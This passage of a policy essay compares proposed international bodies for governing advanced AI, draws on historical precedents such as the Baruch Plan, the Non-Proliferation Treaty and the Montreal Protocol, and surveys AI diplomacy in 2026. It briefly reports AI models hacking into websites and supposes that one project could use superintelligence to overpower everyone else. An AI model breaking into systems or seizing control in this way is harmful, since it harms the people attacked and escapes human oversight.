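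The plan relies heavily on the home government's promise. Governments usually respect foreign shareholders' property, but they have seldom had such a strong reason not to. The American order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can put national security first. Open investment would also not by itself restrain a reckless company in another country, though states could combine it with an inspection agency.

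### How close they come to a state

The table compares the five designs.

| | Framework convention | Inspection agency | MIRI's ban | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | States that accept each protocol | States, by treaty | The United States and China | Member governments | Mainly the home government |
| Who inspects | Mostly each state | International inspectors | A technical body, the United States and China | The project | The home government |
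| Who enforces | Each state | States, perhaps through the Security Council | Member states, with force if necessary | Members, by cutting off trade | The home government and its courts |
| Who builds AGI | Companies or states | Companies or states, within limits | Nobody, while the ban lasts | One joint project | Companies |
| Who votes | Member states | A board of states | The United States and China | Governments, according to shares | Shareholders |
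| Who can leave | Any state, on notice | Any state, on notice | Any state that gives up its larger groups of chips | No stated procedure | Anyone who sells their shares |

None of these bodies would formally be a world government under Koenig-Archibugi's three conditions. The convention and the inspection agency would have no force or taxes of their own. MIRI's ban comes closer, because its rules would in effect apply everywhere and its members could enforce them by war. But the rules would cover only one subject, the Council's members would pay for the organisation, and the soldiers would belong to national armies. It would be more like two great powers policing AI worldwide.

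MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI also has no taxes or army. But if its AI did most of the world's work, its profits could replace taxes, its decisions about what the AI was allowed to do would affect nearly every part of life, and it could build the means to enforce them. Members can stop paying an agency that only inspects AI, or refuse to carry out its decisions, but a project with AGI might not need their money or soldiers. MacAskill's project is therefore more likely to become a world government than the agency in MIRI's draft, even though that draft permits violence. Under open global investment, the home government could gain the same power by seizing the company.

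### What the safeguards can do

A narrow mandate largely answers Somin's objection that nobody could escape a world government, but it is a weaker answer to Caplan's fear that limited bodies grow. MIRI's proposed technical body could redefine forbidden research and lower the limits on computing, subject to the Council's veto, and it would have good reason to do so as algorithms improved. It might eventually control ordinary computers without any change in its official purpose. The treaty could require national parliaments to approve any limit that affected consumers, although this would slow the body's response to a real danger.

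An expiry date protects people against lock-in only if the body's power ends on that date. An inspection agency can dismiss its inspectors and close, but a project with AGI would still have it the day after the treaty expired, and would negotiate the next treaty from a much stronger position. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, only a review every three years. This is defensible for a ban, because with a fixed end date every developer would know when to be ready to race.

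Dividing control reduces the risk that one leader will take over, though less so if the leaders might all turn autocratic together. Its other effects depend on what happens when members disagree. If members of MIRI's Council disagree, the training limits stay in place, but inspectors can't enter a suspected site. In MacAskill's project, disagreement would block the deployment of a new model, but the United States could probably still decide how fast to train the next one. Most of humanity would have no say in either arrangement.

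Neither MIRI's draft nor MacAskill's includes an independent court. Under MIRI's draft, the Council that can amend the rules also settles disputes about them. An Indian court could try an engineer for forbidden research, but could not overturn the international rule she had broken. An independent international court that could hear her case, or that of a country whose data centre was bombed by mistake, would partly answer the republican objection to arbitrary power. It could not physically stop the United States or China, but its judgments might lead other members to stop cooperating with them.

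The right to leave is the best answer to the fear of a permanent tyranny, but it also lets a reckless government escape the rules. MIRI's draft attaches such severe consequences to leaving that the right has little value. The treaty could instead make it hard for one country to leave alone but end the agency's powers if, say, a third of its members withdrew together. A corrupt agency would probably offend many countries, whereas a government determined to build a dangerous system might have few allies. This would work only while the agency depended on its members, so it would be a poor safeguard against a project that already had AGI.

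## Whether states would accept and obey a global authority over AI

The terms for leaving a global authority matter only if states join it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought rulers would refuse to. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French cleric, proposed a federation of Europe in which a congress would settle disputes between rulers and a common army would enforce its decisions. In *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe*, written in 1756, Rousseau called the federation's advantages "immense, manifest, incontestable", but he expected every prince in Europe to reject it.

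### Rousseau's objection

Rousseau argued that peace was in a prince's real interest, because it would make him richer and safer, but not in his apparent interest. Princes wanted to extend their rule abroad and make it more absolute at home, and a federation would end both hopes. It would fix every frontier, and it could not protect a prince from rebels without also protecting his subjects from him. Peace would also benefit all states alike, so a prince who wanted to be stronger than his neighbours would see no gain in it.

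Princes also trusted too much in their own cleverness when they gambled on war. The same mistake could wreck an agreement on AI. Suppose two governments are racing to build superintelligence. An agreement to stop is worth 5 to each, winning the race is worth 10, and losing it costs 10. With even chances, the race is worth nothing on average, so both should sign. But a government that puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent expects

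0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

from the race, and refuses. Any estimate above 75 per cent has this effect. The two governments cannot both be right about such odds, but both can believe them.

Henry IV of France was the one ruler Rousseau knew of who had seriously tried to found a federation. Henry won allies by offering each of them something, such as Milan for the Duke of Savoy and Naples for the Pope, and told almost nobody the alliance's purpose. He meant to begin with a war against the Habsburgs, but an assassin killed him in 1610. Rousseau concluded that only a revolution could create a federation, and that it might do more harm than it prevented. For AI, the nearest equivalent to such a revolution would be a war over data centres, or one project that used superintelligence to overpower everyone else.

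The objection is weaker for elected governments, which lose office if they ruin their voters. Western European states have pooled considerable authority without a revolution, although they began only after two world wars and still have no common army.

Rousseau was more hopeful about obedience. He thought that if the federation existed for a single day, it would last for ever, because rulers would see what they gained from it. His translator, C. E. Vaughan, writing during the First World War, disagreed because he saw no chance that soldiers in a federal army would fight their own countrymen. An AI authority that relied on national armies would have the same problem if it had to act against the United States or China.

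### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to put its most powerful technology, atomic energy, under international control. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed an authority that would own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and other dangerous atomic operations worldwide. The committee reasoned that if states could own such plants, inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. If national ownership were banned, finding a state-owned plant would be enough to prove a violation.

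Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no great power could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition stopped the plan there, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

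Each plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Even after destroying the bombs, American scientists would have known how to make new ones. Historians disagree about whether either government would have signed on any terms.

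Much of this difficulty applies to AI. Under a freeze, the United States would have to give up the chance of a larger lead and China would have to accept staying behind, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. But the gap is much smaller than in 1946, when only one country had the bomb. If the best public Chinese models are a few months behind, both countries could stop at the same time without leaving either helpless. This helps only if Washington thinks it is safe to freeze a lead of that size, and the people Qian questioned there had no clear answer.

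### Inspections and the spread of the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did slow the spread of nuclear weapons, required much less of the strongest states. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had already tested bombs kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had begun work in 1957. In return, they could get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

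In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

Some members cheated. Iraq had a secret weapons programme that inspectors did not uncover until after the Gulf War of 1991, partly because they had been visiting only the sites Iraq declared. States responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but accepting it is voluntary. Libya admitted to a secret programme in 2003. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, thirteen years before its first nuclear test, and the Council failed to stop it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without waiting for the Council.

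The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Many countries had little use for a bomb, and West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Bomb material is also hard to make without large plants. Inspections helped most where a government wanted to prove to its neighbours that it was not building a bomb.

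Inspectors could monitor data centres and chips much as they monitor nuclear sites, but the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be harder to copy. That treaty restrained states that did not have the weapon, whereas the most dangerous AI projects are likely to be in the countries that are already ahead. The United States and China might both like a treaty that let them continue and stopped everyone else, but it would leave those projects running. The Baruch Plan tried to restrain the leading state as well, which is a large part of why it failed.

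### The ozone layer

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, richer countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Every UN member has since joined, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040.

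This did not require a world government. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply and, from the early 1990s, a fund that paid for the change. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, much as a climate club would penalise outsiders. Above all, a country that cheated gained only slightly cheaper refrigerators and foam.

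Even so, cheating occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. The scientists hadn't needed permission to enter a factory, because they could measure the gas in the air thousands of kilometres away.

AI also has few leading producers, and states could restrict chip exports as a trade penalty. But a system that a government thinks will decide the next war has no harmless substitute, and a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Chesterman adds that scientists do not agree about the danger of AI. He finds the comparison with climate change more worrying, because scientists largely agree about that problem and governments still struggle to act.

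### What people tell pollsters

A government that wanted to join a global authority might also need its voters to accept it. Polls have found considerable support for world government, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The economist Robin Hanson collects several polls in *Is World Government Inevitable?*, published on Overcoming Bias. In one from March 1951, 49 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with "power to control the armed forces of all nations", including their own, and 36 per cent did not.

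A 1993 survey of 1,200 Americans, paid for by a group that campaigned for world federation, used much gentler wording. Its question was about a "limited, democratic world government" as an aid to practical law enforcement at home and abroad. About 58 per cent thought this essential or helpful, and 35 per cent disagreed. The two results cannot show whether Americans had become keener on world government, because the 1993 question added two reassuring adjectives and left out the army.

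Hanson also cites a 2006–2007 poll of 21,890 people in 18 countries and the Palestinian territories. Large majorities wanted the United Nations to have a standing peacekeeping force, regulate the arms trade and investigate human rights abuses. He treats these results as support for world government, but a United Nations with all three powers would still have no authority to tax.

Hanson gives the most recent figure in a note added in July 2026, reporting that about 72 per cent of the world supported "a democratic world government focused on global issues", but he gives no details of the survey. The wording avoids two of the main objections, since a democratic government would not be Kant's despotism and one focused on global issues would leave schools and taxes alone. The figure is therefore better evidence that people like the idea of a limited federation than that they would vote for a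 particular one.

The same effect could occur with questions about international AI rules. An American might agree that countries should cooperate to make AI safe, but refuse to let foreign inspectors close an American data centre. She might change her mind again on hearing that the same inspectors could close a Chinese one. Her support for cooperation in general is therefore weak evidence of which inspection powers she would accept.

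### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have discussed AI much more in 2026 than before, but they have accepted hardly any duties.

| | Who takes part | What binds them | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Nothing; it advises governments | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | Any UN member | Nothing; it is a forum | Nobody |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 21 September | 22 leaders at first | A political statement | Nobody |
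| Paris Call, 9 November | Six states and ten companies at first | Voluntary pledges | Each signatory |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Governments, companies and researchers | Nothing; the hosts issued an appeal | Nobody |
| US-China talks, September and November | The two governments | Mostly spoken understandings | The two governments |
| Autonomous weapons decision, 21 November | States at a UN arms conference | A mandate to draft rules | Nobody yet |

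The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the panel's 40 members in early 2026, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI before, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports. This was a real increase in participation, since in 2024 about a hundred states belonged to none of the seven main international AI initiatives, according to a UN estimate that Chesterman cites.

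The call that Finland and Norway launched in September went further than the UN had. Its signatories wanted mandatory testing before companies release advanced models, and they asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain levels of ability. The first to sign included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China or Britain, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By late November, 32 states and the European Commission supported the call, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

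Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like a new body under the United Nations, modelled on the IAEA. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) explains that he left its form open because some governments distrust the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause in development. Still, the day after the launch, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports.

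The Paris Call is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the ten companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies promised to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders test them and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that the US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, but his government did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on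 AI safety and security*.

The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). In a later message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed, and he argued that companies should have to accept the principles to sell in the signatories' markets, dpa-AFX reports. If the European Union adopted that rule, the Paris Call would begin to resemble a club with a penalty for staying out.

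In Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would help each country build its own system for assessing risks, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Many countries need the help, since rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and the poorest have six. Guterres also wants about $3 billion for a fund to build such skills, but nobody pledged any money. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue both plans.

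Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that her government should be able to switch off an AI system it has bought, and that suppliers should have to accept this as a condition of sale. This would not require a global authority, but Barbados is a small customer, and a company could decline to sell there. Companies would find it harder to refuse a large group of countries that made the same demand.

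The United States and China have mostly talked to each other instead. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, so there is no text to hold them to.

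Two days before the Bridgetown summit, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva, states gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a longer path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Chesterman observes that in the earlier talks, states that were more able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even nonbinding commitments.

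### Growing cooperation, or proof that it fails?

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can point to how fast it has spread. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill says that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. International human rights law also began with broad but shallow promises. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was not legally binding, but states later wrote many of its principles into treaties.

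This comparison is weak because human rights law developed slowly. The two main treaties took effect only in 1976, 28 years after the declaration. The number of signatures is also a poor measure of progress, because most signatories have no project that could endanger the world. Kenya, for example, gives up very little by promising to control frontier AI. The exceptions are OpenAI and Anthropic, which build such systems and still signed the Paris Call. But their promises have required little of them so far, and neither company can promise that the American government will hold back.

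The opposite view is that states will not bind themselves until a higher authority makes them or a disaster frightens them. Chesterman thinks major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. The absence of American and Chinese commitments in 2026 fits this view. So does the origin of the Bridgetown summit, which began the year's diplomacy. Gill traces it to incidents in which AI models hacked into websites, which were alarming enough to lead to a meeting but not a treaty.

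A government that refuses to let inspectors into one data centre is unlikely to accept a world parliament that could send them into all of its data centres. A higher authority could then arise only after a disaster or by force.

Disaster does not reliably lead states to accept a global authority either. The Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, produced more agreement. Within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. These were narrow agreements between frightened enemies. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents resembles the direct line.

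The record gives reason to expect states to cooperate voluntarily on sharing tests and reporting incidents, where a country that takes part loses little. It gives much less reason to expect voluntary restraint from a government that thinks it can win a race. The present agreements can still be useful, because preparation can affect what states do once they are frightened. States signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so they already had a forum and a shared body of research when the discovery alarmed them.

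The framework that Guterres wants by November 2027 could prepare for an AI crisis in the same way, but only if it includes some practice at verification. The United States and China could start by letting each other's inspectors count the chips in a single data centre. This would show each country whether the other keeps a small agreement, without requiring either to slow its AI development.
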